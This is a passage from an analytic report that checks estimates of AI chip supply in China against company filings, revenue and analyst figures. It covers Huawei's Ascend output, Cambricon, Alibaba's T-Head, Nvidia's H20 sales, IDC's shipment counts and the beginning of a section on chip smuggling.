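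Other estimates of SMIC's output are much higher. SemiAnalysis expected about 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that Morgan Stanley expected 7,000 wafers a month, with 78 dies on each and a 30 per cent yield, which makes almost 2 million good dies over a full year. The source, a snippet of a bank report posted on social media, is weak. It also gives SMIC's 2025 revenue from these chips as 58.5 million yuan, which at the quoted price of 50,000 yuan each would pay for only 1,170 Ascend 910B chips. If the figure should be 58.5 billion yuan, it implies about 1.2 million chips.

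Estimates of Chinese-made dies range from about 0.6 million to 2.5 million, and the Commerce Department's number fits only the bottom of that range. IDC's count can't show which estimate is right, because it doesn't separate Ascends by who made their dies. It does show that 200,000 was a poor answer to Huizenga's question, because a member of Congress who wanted to know how many AI chips Huawei could supply needed a number that included the TSMC dies.

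### CFR's reading of SemiAnalysis

McGuire based the 2025 scenarios on three public figures: the Commerce Department's 200,000, reports of a Huawei plan for 300,000 to 400,000, and a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. But SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025 was 805,000. It estimated that Huawei could complete 250,000 to 300,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 ("next year" in the article) with about 2 million stacks of memory from CXMT. The 200,000 at the bottom of the range McGuire cited is a reported number that SemiAnalysis mentions in the article and rejects.

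The confusion comes partly from the article, where one sentence describes production growing "from 805k this year to 1,175k in 2025", although 2025 was the current year. But the article gives 805,000 for "this year" more than once.

McGuire made a second mistake with the same source, writing that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies. SemiAnalysis's figure was 1.5 million chips, which would take about 2.5 million dies.

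These errors explain how McGuire came to call 800,000 "double the highest public estimates". The Wall Street Journal and SemiAnalysis had published figures above 800,000 months earlier, and Mizuho and Bernstein had published 700,000. McGuire's scenario included only 910Cs, so a comparison with 910C estimates would be fairer. The highest of those was SemiAnalysis's 653,000, and 800,000 is only 1.2 times that.

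McGuire's median of 400,000 probably comes from the February Financial Times report. If so, it counts a plan for 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs as 400,000 910Cs. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the original plan comes to 179,000 H100e and McGuire's version to 308,000. Counting every chip as the stronger model partly offset the chips missing from the estimate.

McGuire was arguing to keep the controls, and low output by Huawei supported that argument. But the aggressive case was meant to show that the conclusion held even if Huawei did far better than expected. A reader who trusted the label "aggressive" would have thought 800,000 very unlikely, although it was close to the best estimate available.

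### 2024, and whether Huawei had the parts

Epoch AI found that analysts mostly agreed on Huawei's 2024 output of the 910B. The Chinese technology outlet 36kr reported about 400,000, while Bernstein and SemiAnalysis each estimated 450,000. The Financial Times was the exception, at 200,000. SemiAnalysis also estimated around 50,000 910Cs, and its total for the year was 507,000.

Nvidia told the US government that Huawei had sold between 200,000 and 450,000 chips in 2024, according to The Wire China. The ends of that range match the Financial Times and Bernstein figures, as one would expect if Nvidia compiled it from other estimates. SemiAnalysis's total is higher. Nvidia's low starting point made Huawei's growth look dramatic, since sales grew by a factor of 2.2 to 5 in a year by Nvidia's figures, compared with 1.6 by SemiAnalysis's.

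SemiAnalysis's unit counts also make it possible to check whether Huawei had enough parts. Nearly all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, so it is simplest to treat each as having one die:

2024: 507,000 dies

2025: 152,000 + (2 × 653,000) = 1,458,000 dies

Total: 1,965,000 dies

This is the number of dies in finished, working chips. If a quarter of packages failed, as CSIS's sources said, Huawei would have used about 2.6 million dies. With the 80 per cent packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, it would have used about 2.5 million. Counting the 2024 910Cs properly adds only about 50,000 dies before losses.

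A bank of 2.9 million dies would have covered both years even after packaging losses, with 300,000 to 400,000 left over. If the bank was closer to 2 million, the minimum CSIS gave, SMIC must have supplied roughly the remaining half million. Either way, an output of 805,000 in 2025 was physically possible with little help from SMIC.

The narrow reading of Kessler's figure also fits within the budget of 2.9 million TSMC dies. If 200,000 of the Ascends that IDC counted used SMIC's dies and the other 612,000 used TSMC's, Huawei would have used about 2.15 million TSMC dies over the two years, assuming SemiAnalysis's mix of models and the same packaging losses.

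Memory was in shorter supply. A 910B uses four of the stockpiled 16-gigabyte stacks, and a 910C uses eight. The chips in SemiAnalysis's estimates for 2024 and 2025 would therefore contain about 7.9 million stacks, or 10.5 million including those lost in failed packages. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million foreign stacks in China, which is 10.4 million. On those assumptions Huawei would have had almost none left by the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected a shortage by then. Epoch AI, which deducts stacks for only the last part of 2024's production, calculates that enough remained for another 280,000 910Cs.

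Nvidia's estimate of a million looks hard to reach on this measure, though not impossible. Making another 195,000 910Cs would have taken about 2.1 million more memory stacks, so Huawei would have needed nearly all of the 13 million or a steady supply of smuggled memory.

### Whether IDC's count is a good check

Reuters' report doesn't explain how IDC reached the Huawei figure. IDC's 2025 figure for Cambricon, a chipmaker that publishes its sales, was around 116,000 cards, close to the 117,436 units Cambricon reported selling. That is reassuring, but IDC may have used Cambricon's accounts, and no such accounts exist for Huawei's chips.

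The close match with SemiAnalysis's 805,000 is harder to interpret. IDC may have reached its number independently, or it may have seen SemiAnalysis's figure, which had been public for almost seven months. Both firms could also have heard about the Huawei plan that the Wall Street Journal reported in the spring. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 isn't an independent check, because it relies on SemiAnalysis.

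It is also not certain what IDC counted. Its figure covers cards shipped in China and so excludes exports, though Kessler expected few or none of those. A larger possible problem is that IDC counted the two dies in each 910C separately. The 812,000 could then represent only 512,000 chips, made up of the 300,000 910Cs that Bloomberg's sources described, each counted twice, and 212,000 910Bs. However, the word "cards" and Huawei's reported revenue both suggest that IDC counted each 910C once.

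Huawei has released one relevant number. In a speech on 18 September, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, the Huawei executive Eric Xu said the company had deployed more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 systems since March (Xu, 2025). Each holds up to 384 910Cs, so 300 full systems would contain about 115,000 chips. This one product could have used more 910Cs in six months than the full-year plan reported by the Financial Times. But 115,000 is only 18 per cent of SemiAnalysis's 653,000. Huawei could have sold the rest in smaller servers or later in the year, but Xu gave no total to confirm this.

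Revenue is more useful for estimating Huawei's output. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Huawei took $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025. That works out to about $9,200 per chip for 812,000 chips, or $37,500 for 200,000. The higher price is 50% more than the roughly $25,000 that Nvidia received on average for chips of the H100's generation, by Epoch AI's calculation from Jensen Huang's disclosures. Chinese buyers are unlikely to have paid that much for weaker chips, so the revenue figure is good evidence, independent of IDC, that Huawei's total was not 200,000.

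However, $9,200 seems low if four fifths of the chips were 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon's Siyuan 590, which has about a third of the 910C's arithmetic performance, sold for about $8,500. Zafar describes a Morgan Stanley snippet that gives prices of 50,000 yuan for a 910B and 110,000 yuan for a 910C, or about $6,900 and $15,300 at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Those prices imply very different revenues for different mixes of the two chips.

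| Estimate for 2025 | 910Bs | 910Cs | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | $11.0 billion |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | $7.8 billion |
| McGuire, median | 0 | 400,000 | $6.1 billion |
| Financial Times plan | 300,000 | 100,000 | $3.6 billion |

Bernstein's even split comes closest to the reported revenue of $7.5 billion. For IDC's total of 812,000 to produce that revenue, Huawei would have had to sell about 220,000 910Cs and 590,000 910Bs, which is closer to Bloomberg's figure of 300,000 910Cs than to SemiAnalysis's 653,000. If IDC had counted dies, 812,000 of them would have brought in at most $6.2 billion, which is some evidence that it counted packages.

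All of this is uncertain. The prices come from the same weak source, and Zafar describes them as what the chips cost Huawei, which may be less than customers paid. If customers paid more, the same revenue would correspond to fewer 910Cs. But large customers may have got discounts, and Huawei may not book revenue on chips it keeps for its own cloud business. Either would allow for more 910Cs.

The mix of chips affects total computing power because a 910C counts for more than twice as much as a 910B. IDC's 812,000 chips come to about 559,000 H100e if the mix matches SemiAnalysis's estimate, but about 372,000 if it matches what the revenue suggests. SemiAnalysis's score of 0.99 covers only the number of chips, so its estimate of their computing power could still be 50% too high.

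McGuire's median case is also closer when measured in computing power. Its 308,000 H100e is between 0.55 and 0.83 of the total, depending on the mix of chips, compared with 0.49 when counting chips. The main conclusion still holds. McGuire calculated that 800,000 910Cs would equal 5.3 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2025, as quoted in The Wire China. With some 910Bs among them, the 812,000 chips that IDC counted would equal between 3 and 5 per cent.

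## Other Chinese chipmakers, checked against their own filings

Huawei publishes no sales count, but some of its smaller rivals have to tell investors how many chips they sell. They therefore offer a better test of estimating methods, although they contribute less to the total. ChinaTalk's April 2026 count covers nine of them and estimates that together they had sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei's 1.25 million. Most of their chips are much weaker, so they provide only about 204,000 H100e, or 23 per cent of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese designers. If all nine counts were wrong by half in the same direction, that total would change by 11 per cent, about the same as from a 15 per cent error in Huawei's count.

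### Cambricon

Cambricon (寒武纪), a Beijing company spun out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes nearly all its money from one accelerator, the Siyuan 590. Its annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 "intelligent chips and boards" produced, 117,436 sold and 857,057 in stock (寒武纪, 2026).

Two banks estimated Cambricon's output before its annual report came out, and IDC published its figure afterward. JP Morgan expected 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC. Goldman Sachs expected Cambricon to make 142,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware (*Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*), or to ship 145,000, according to Wccftech (*Goldman Sachs Forced To Chase After China's NVIDIA Cambricon*).

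| Estimator | Figure for 2025 | What it covers | Score against the annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan | 25,000–30,000 | Large chips from SMIC, counted at the wafer stage | 0.20–0.23 (units produced) |
| Goldman Sachs | 142,000 | Chips made | 1.11 (units produced) |
| Goldman Sachs | 145,000 | Chips shipped | 1.23 (units sold) |
| IDC | 116,000 | Cards shipped | 0.99 (units sold) |

JP Morgan's estimate for 2025 was close to Cambricon's 2024 output, which was about 25,000 units based on the growth rate in the annual report. Timing can't explain why the estimate was too low. Tom's Hardware reported that the bank counted chips at the wafer stage and thought SMIC needed eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend 910C. For a company growing as fast as Cambricon, a wafer count should be higher than the year's sales, because some of those wafers become chips sold the following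 year.

Cambricon may have had dies from another factory, or dies that SMIC made earlier. Its annual report doesn't name its suppliers, so it doesn't show whether either happened. A small error in the estimate of SMIC's production would also be enough to explain JP Morgan's shortfall of roughly 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* gives a reported yield of 20 per cent for the Siyuan 590. If the chip's die is about the size of an Ascend's, SMIC gets 16 good ones from a wafer, and the shortfall amounts to some 520 wafers a month. That is less than 3 per cent of CSIS's estimate of SMIC's 7-nanometre production, so a model of the whole factory can easily miss it.

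Cambricon's revenue was a better guide. *寒武纪* (金, 2026) reports the company's growth for the first half of 2026, which implies revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. Even at 80,000 yuan a chip, the highest market price Epoch AI cites, that would pay for about 36,000 chips in six months, more than JP Morgan expected from SMIC in the whole year.

#### From units sold to Siyuan 590s

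The 117,436 units include cheap chips for small devices, which the industry calls edge chips. Epoch AI removes them in five steps:

1. Production rose by 409.84 per cent in 2025, so Cambricon made 127,673 ÷ 5.0984 = 25,042 units in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that all of these were 590s and that Cambricon sold them that year.
2. Sales rose by 201.57 per cent, so Cambricon sold about 38,943 units in 2024. Epoch AI takes the other 13,901 to be edge chips.
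3. Edge products brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan per chip.
4. They brought in 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At the same price, that is 7,204 chips.
5. Subtracting these leaves 117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s, which come to about 29,000 H100e.

The first assumption is the boldest. The 13,901 units in the second step are the amount by which Cambricon's 2024 sales exceeded its 2024 production, so Epoch AI is in effect assuming that everything Cambricon sold from old stock was an edge chip.

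The stock figure of 857,057 units suggests that this is about right. Epoch AI estimates that each 590 cost Cambricon about 26,000 yuan to make, so that many would have cost more than 22 billion yuan. Cambricon valued its entire inventory, including raw materials, at 4.9 billion. Most of the units must therefore be far cheaper products, or old enough for Cambricon to have written down their value. Adding them to the year's sales as unsold accelerators would overstate Cambricon's supply about eightfold.

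The price of edge chips matters much less. If it had halved in 2025, Cambricon would have sold 14,400 of them and about 103,000 590s, only 7 per cent below Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI treats every unit that isn't an edge chip as a 590, so its figure could include older data-centre chips. Its method implies an average price of 58,760 yuan, just under the reported market range of 60,000 to 80,000. Bulk discounts or a few older chips would explain the gap. Whatever the mix, Cambricon can't have sold more than 117,436 590s, unless it counts a board with two chips as one unit.

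Epoch AI also checks its 2024 Cambricon figure of 25,042 against purchases by the company's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance. That customer provided 79.1 per cent of Cambricon's revenue that year, and ByteDance bought about 20,000 590s according to outside reports, which is 80 per cent of 25,042. The two shares match well, but whoever produced the 20,000 figure may have worked it out from the same revenue share.

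Epoch AI built its 2025 count from the annual report, so the report can't also be used to test that count. It can be used to test a model based only on revenue. Dividing Cambricon's exact data-centre revenue by the market price range would have given 81,000 to 108,000 chips. Using the average price from 2024, when ByteDance was probably getting a steep discount, would have given 139,000, which is 26 per cent too high. The higher figure is close to Goldman Sachs's 142,000, but Goldman hasn't published its model, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

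IDC may have scored 0.99 only because it used Cambricon's annual report, which came out about two weeks before Reuters reported IDC's figures. IDC's figure of 116,000 is closer to Cambricon's total for all units than to the 110,232 left after removing edge chips, which is what we would expect if IDC had started from the company's total.

ChinaTalk's estimate that Cambricon has sold 170,000 chips to date would be about right for March 2026 but 26 per cent too high for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to 135,000, and Cambricon's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 corresponds to another 49,000 chips at the 2025 price.

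Unsold goods will make the 2026 figures harder to interpret. 金 reports that Cambricon's inventory had grown to 8.25 billion yuan by the end of June, more than its first-half revenue of 6 billion yuan. Some of that inventory is raw material and some may be finished accelerators. A supply-chain model would count the finished accelerators as output, but a revenue-based model would miss them until a customer paid. Edge chips will hardly affect the figures, because they brought in only 877,000 yuan in those six months.

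### Alibaba's T-Head

T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company, makes accelerators called Zhenwu. ChinaTalk's figure of 470,000 chips is a running total and IDC's figure of 265,000 covers only 2025, so both can be right. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced the 470,000 figure on an earnings call on 19 March 2026, according to 杨's *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO* (2026). That total runs to the end of February, according to AIX财经's *平头哥独立上市，阿里图什么？* (2026).

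If both are right, T-Head delivered about 205,000 chips in total before 2025 and in the first two months of 2026. Later deliveries suggest how many came from each period. IT之家's *阿里平头哥真武 AI 芯片累计出货超 56 万片，开源 T-Head SAIL 软件栈* (2026) reports that cumulative deliveries had passed 560,000 by 18 July. That is at least 20,000 a month since February, compared with an average of 22,000 a month in IDC's figure for 2025. At about that rate, January and February would account for about 40,000 of the 205,000 chips, and some 160,000 would date from before 2025.

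That seems like a lot for a business whose sales took off only recently, but T-Head's early chips went mainly to Alibaba, where outsiders would have had trouble seeing them. Alternatively, IDC may have missed some of the chips Alibaba installed in its own data centres in 2025, in which case its figure of 265,000 is too low and fewer chips date from earlier years.

The two figures rule out the possibility that a typical T-Head card carries two chips, because IDC's 265,000 cards would then contain 530,000 chips, more than the 470,000 T-Head had delivered in total by February. T-Head also designs several small chips for consumer and industrial devices, but these are unlikely to be inflating the total. 杨 describes the 470,000 only as chips, but AIX财经 specifies GPUs, the type of processor used as AI accelerators, and IT之家 gives the later total for Zhenwu chips alone.

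No public filing supports these numbers. T-Head applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing on 11 September 2026, and Alibaba revealed the application two months later. Until T-Head publishes a prospectus, its totals are unaudited company announcements. They also affect the combined estimate more than Cambricon's do. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate of 0.15 H100e per chip, T-Head's 470,000 chips equal 70,500 H100e, about a third of the total for all nine companies.

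### The companies with prospectuses, and Kunlunxin

Several of the other chipmakers have gone public or applied to. Moore Threads listed in Shanghai on 5 December 2025 (Chi, 2026, *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*), and MetaX and Enflame were also trading by November 2026 (字母榜, 2026, *平头哥要上市，阿里AI的第一个“大结果”*). Kunlunxin, the chip company controlled by the search firm Baidu, filed confidentially to list in Hong Kong in January 2026. Baidu said in November that the application was still at that stage, so there is no public prospectus to check estimates against.

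ChinaTalk writes that its figures for Chinese chipmakers can be derived directly from company reports. Its figures are still second-hand, and the table below compares them with IDC's, not with the filings. Reuters reported IDC's figures for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar only as rounded shares of the 1.65 million cards that Chinese companies shipped, so each of those figures could be off by about 8,000 cards either way.

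| Company | Chips sold to date (ChinaTalk) | Date of that total | H100e | Cards shipped in 2025 (IDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | Not given | 25,800 | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | Not given | 26,560 | about 83,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | About mid-2025 | 15,000 | Not listed |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 30 June 2025 | 9,600 | about 50,000 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | Not given | 6,075 | about 66,000 |
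| Moore Threads | 25,000 | About mid-2025 | 3,750 | Not listed |
| Biren | 12,000 | Not given | 2,304 | Not listed |

For Kunlunxin, Hygon and Iluvatar, the running total is larger than IDC's figure for 2025, so the two are compatible. This is a loose test, because Kunlunxin's running total of 200,000 would exceed the true 2025 figure even if IDC's count were 40 per cent too low.

IDC's number for MetaX fails the test if the 25,000 total runs to April 2026, because a company can't ship more in one year than in its whole history. If the total stops in mid-2025, like Iluvatar's, MetaX would have had to ship at least 33,000 cards in the second half of that year. That jump is possible in a market where Cambricon's sales tripled, but IDC may also have included cards with weaker chips that ChinaTalk left out. Cards with two chips can't explain the gap, because they would make IDC's number smaller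 than ChinaTalk's.

ChinaTalk adds totals from mid-2025 for some companies to a total from February 2026 for T-Head, which biases its sum downwards by leaving out months of rapid growth. The effect is small. Replacing MetaX's 25,000 with IDC's 66,000 would add about 10,000 H100e, or 1 per cent of the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese designers.

The IDC figures published by Khaleej Times don't list Moore Threads, Biren or Enflame by name. Subtracting the named companies' cards leaves about 143,000 for all other Chinese suppliers in 2025, give or take 25,000 for rounding. ChinaTalk's totals for the three companies add up to 117,000. This is consistent with the IDC remainder but hardly confirms it, because ChinaTalk's totals include chips from earlier years and the remainder also has to cover smaller firms such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, each of which has shipped at least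 10,000 units.

Moore Threads' revenue would not help much in estimating how many AI chips it has sold. Chi reports that the company took in 1.736 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But it sells complete computing clusters as well as chips, and its processors also handle graphics, so dividing its revenue by the price of an AI chip would count servers, networking equipment and graphics cards as accelerators.

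## Nvidia chips sold legally to China up to 2025

Revenue is a better guide to Nvidia's AI chip sales than to Moore Threads', because Nvidia reports its AI hardware separately from its gaming cards. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so nearly all the revenue from those chips came from Chinese buyers. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that the company sold about 1.5 million H20s before the US cut off sales in April 2025. IDC, however, counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025 alone.

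### From revenue to chips

In outline, the model divides almost $18 billion of H20 sales by about $12,000 a chip, which gives about 1.5 million chips. Nvidia doesn't publish the $18 billion, so it has to be built up from other figures. With round inputs taken from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of "Compute" revenue, which excludes networking equipment, for the year from February 2024 to January 2025.
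2. Software and cloud services make up 1 to 5 per cent of that. Taking off 3 per cent leaves about $99 billion of hardware.
3. H20s made up about 13 per cent, or $12.9 billion.
4. At an average price of $12,200, that is 1.06 million chips.
5. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025. At $11,400 each, that is about 400,000 chips.
6. The total is 1.46 million chips, sold for $17.5 billion.

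Epoch AI uses ranges instead of single numbers in its model, and the medians in its *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* add up to 1,495,352 H20s. The table of these medians also implies H20 sales of $17.9 billion, but that is the chip count multiplied by a flat $12,000 per chip, so it can't be used to check the count.

Price is the largest uncertainty. Epoch AI allows for a 2024 price of $10,000 to $15,000, which would give between 860,000 and 1.29 million chips in step 4. Each percentage point in the 13 per cent share changes the result by about 81,000 chips. The 13 per cent comes from China's share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, which could include products other than the H20. But the $4.6 billion of H20 sales in spring 2025 was also about 13 per cent of Compute revenue, so the figure is probably about right.

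Epoch AI's count seems to include some H20s that never went to China. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025), but Epoch AI lists 17,168 for July to September and none after that. Epoch AI spreads each of Nvidia's financial quarters evenly over the calendar, so those 17,168 chips are the July share of about 58,000 counted between late April and late July. Removing all 58,000 lowers the total by 4 per cent, to about 1.44 million.

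### The four chips

ChinaTalk took its counts of legally sold Nvidia chips from Epoch AI's data.

| Chip | Period of legal sale to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
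| Total | | 1,930,641 | 440,619 |

The figures look much more exact than they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that it leaves many estimates unrounded only because they add up slightly more accurately that way. The H800 count, for example, depends on an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000. If the average price was $35,000, Nvidia sold about 100,000 H800s.

The A100 figure is the weakest, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. Estimating how many went to China therefore requires estimating its share of sales as well as the total. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership relies on Nvidia's disclosures about its Chinese revenue.

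It is also unclear which years the A100 figure covers. ChinaTalk presents it as China's purchases over the two years before the October 2022 controls, but Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin only in 2022. If the 197,789 chips were all sold in 2022, the count omits everything China bought in 2020 and 2021, and China bought about a third of the 589,000 A100s that Nvidia sold worldwide up to the end of that September. That would be a surprisingly large share, because China accounted for only 19 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales while the A800 and H800 were legal. If the figure includes 2020 and 2021, ChinaTalk's article doesn't give a source for the earlier numbers.

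Doubling the A100 figure would add only about 2 per cent to ChinaTalk's total for all the computing power available to China.

### How accurate the model has been

Jensen Huang's disclosures of sales up to October 2025 exclude China, so they can be used to check Epoch AI's method but not its H20 count. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hopper chips against Huang's 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwells against his 3 million (shown on his slide as 6 million dies). The errors nearly cancel, so the combined total is only 2 per cent too low. One explanation Epoch AI considers is that it assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

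The Hopper result is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI used Huang's figure to help set the prices that produced the match. Its *Changelog* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The fix pushed the Hopper count above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back to almost where it had been.

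A version of the model that used Huang's figures only for price would have been less accurate. Huang said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to them. At $25,000 a chip, that revenue would imply 5 million Hoppers, a quarter too many. Some of the extra revenue may have come from server parts, or from the L40, a cheaper data-centre card that Epoch AI doesn't count separately. Blackwell is a fairer test, and the model's estimate for it was 15 per cent too low.

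In July 2024 SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would ship more than 1 million H20s that year for over $12 billion, according to TechNode's *Nvidia may earn 12 billion from shipping one million H20 AI chips* (2024). The revenue-based model estimates 962,746 for the calendar year, so the forecast of 1 million was 1.04 times the model's figure. The forecast was fairly early, because by Epoch AI's count Nvidia had shipped only 363,000 of those chips by the end of June.

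These two numbers are not fully independent. Epoch AI based its price range partly on analysts' reports, including one from February 2025 that again put 2024 shipments at about 1 million and revenue at over $12 billion. Any estimate that divides roughly $12 billion by roughly $12,000 per chip will give about a million chips. The agreement on revenue is more meaningful, because Epoch AI derived its figure from Nvidia's accounts.

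Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* cites a Nikkei Asia report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had accumulated around 1 million H20s, or about a year's supply. That would be roughly 70 per cent of the 1.44 million in the adjusted count, a plausible share for China's three largest internet companies.

### IDC's 2.2 million cards

Epoch AI's model puts H20 sales to China in 2025 at 532,606, or about 475,000 without those from the July quarter. IDC's figure for Nvidia is more than four times as high, and exceeds even the 1.93 million A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s that ChinaTalk counts over almost five years.

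Ordinary error in the model can't explain this gap. Even if H20 sales had been at the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval every quarter, the total since February 2024 would be only 1.89 million. Selling 2.2 million H20s in 2025 at $11,400 each would have brought Nvidia $25 billion, four times the H20 revenue in the model for that year. The two counts would agree only if the average price were about $2,800. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* reports that Nvidia cut the H20's price, but every price Epoch AI cites is around $12,000 or more. The more powerful H200 can't explain the gap either, because it didn't reach Chinese buyers until August 2026.

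IDC was therefore probably counting something besides H20s sold in 2025. There are several candidates.

Stock held by distributors could explain only part of IDC's higher count. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker. Some H20s from late 2024 would therefore have reached their final buyers in 2025, when IDC may have counted them. But a six-month delay for every chip would raise the 2025 figure only to about 1.12 million. Even if every H20 ever sold had reached its user in 2025, IDC's count would be 700,000 too high.

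**Unfilled orders.** IFP wrote in 2025 that Chinese companies were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. Adding these to the chips Nvidia sold that year gives about 1.83 million, though the total is probably lower because some of the orders may have been filled before the cut-off. This is closer to IDC's figure, but Reuters, which reported IDC's figures in April 2026, described them as shipments, and by then IDC had had plenty of time to remove orders that never shipped.

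Smuggled chips probably don't explain the whole gap of about 1.67 million cards. ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 is 312,000 H100e, which would be 312,000 cards if they were all H100s and fewer if some were Blackwells. The gap is slightly larger than the top of Epoch AI's interval for all smuggling up to the end of 2025, even if every smuggled chip was an H100. IDC also gets some of its data from vendors and distributors, who are unlikely to report illegal sales.

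**Servers outside China.** IDC may have counted chips by the nationality of the company using them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. At $35,000 to $45,000 per chip, that would be about 100,000 to 130,000 chips. ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the compute Chinese companies rent abroad is about 1.03 million H100e. Even if this were all H100s installed in 2025, adding them to the H20s and the smuggled chips would give only 1.87 million chips. The upper ends of ChinaTalk's ranges could make up the difference from IDC's count, but many of the rented chips are newer models that each count as more than one H100e, so there must be fewer chips than the H100e figure suggests.

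Epoch AI leaves out the L40, gaming cards and professional graphics cards, which are cheap enough to add many units without much revenue. At an assumed $3,000 each, 1.67 million of them would cost about $5 billion. Data centres provide close to 90 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, which leaves roughly $20 billion a year worldwide for everything else. China would have to account for about a quarter of that, or less if some of the units were L40 cards, which is a large share but possible. The main objection is that Reuters calls the products "AI accelerator cards", a term that would not normally include gaming hardware.

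IDC's figure for AMD in China in 2025 is about 160,000 cards, according to Khaleej Times. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, says Chinese buyers have only ever bought 32,500 MI308Xs, AMD's equivalent of the H20. This discrepancy is about as large as the one for Nvidia. Smuggling is a poor explanation, because the reported cases overwhelmingly involve Nvidia chips. A broad definition that includes less powerful cards would inflate IDC's figures for both companies.

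Counting lost orders would also explain the gap. AMD said the April 2025 controls would cost it $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion over the year. That equals 100,000 to 180,000 chips at $10,000 to $15,000 each, Epoch AI's price range for the similar MI300X. IDC's figure of 160,000 falls within that range, but this may well be a coincidence. Lesser cards remain the most likely explanation because they can fill the whole gap and don't require IDC to have counted cancelled orders as shipments, but only IDC could confirm this.

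### What this means for IDC's other figures

Chinese chipmakers' share of the market is the least reliable of IDC's published results. Reuters reported it as 41 per cent, but replacing IDC's Nvidia figure with Epoch AI's 533,000 H20s would raise it to 70 per cent. The two shares lead to very different conclusions about whether export controls handed the market to Huawei and its rivals.

IDC's unit counts also don't show who supplied the most computing power. Nvidia shipped 2.7 times as many cards as Huawei by IDC's count, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power. Both could be true, because even if all 2.2 million Nvidia cards had been H20s, they would come to about 330,000 H100e, less than the 372,000 to 559,000 H100e estimated for Huawei's 812,000 chips.

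IDC's Huawei count doesn't depend on its Nvidia count, and its figure for Cambricon was close to the company's own. But if IDC used a broad definition for Nvidia, it may have done the same for Huawei, and some of the 812,000 could be cards weaker than the 910B. That would help explain why Huawei's reported revenue came to only about $9,200 per chip. If a fifth of the cards were weaker ones, Huawei would have shipped about 650,000 910Bs and 910Cs, and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 would be 24 per cent too high instead of almost exactly right. Bernstein's 700,000 would be the better estimate, at 8 per cent too high. The Commerce Department's 200,000 would still be less than a third of the total.

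## Chips smuggled into China

Nvidia's accounts don't show smuggling, so researchers have extrapolated from court cases, press investigations and sellers' advertisements. Their estimates have risen greatly since 2023, when they expected even a serious smuggling effort to bring in only thousands of chips a year. By April 2026, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined was 466,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100e. Nobody has an actual count, so researchers can check this estimate only against new cases and a study of trade statistics.

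### The 2023 forecasts

Grunewald and Aird wrote *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They expected only hundreds of restricted chips to reach China in 2023. For 2025, they expected 5,500 chips, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000, and gradual growth after that, if groups linked to China tried to smuggle on a large scale and the US took no new countermeasures.

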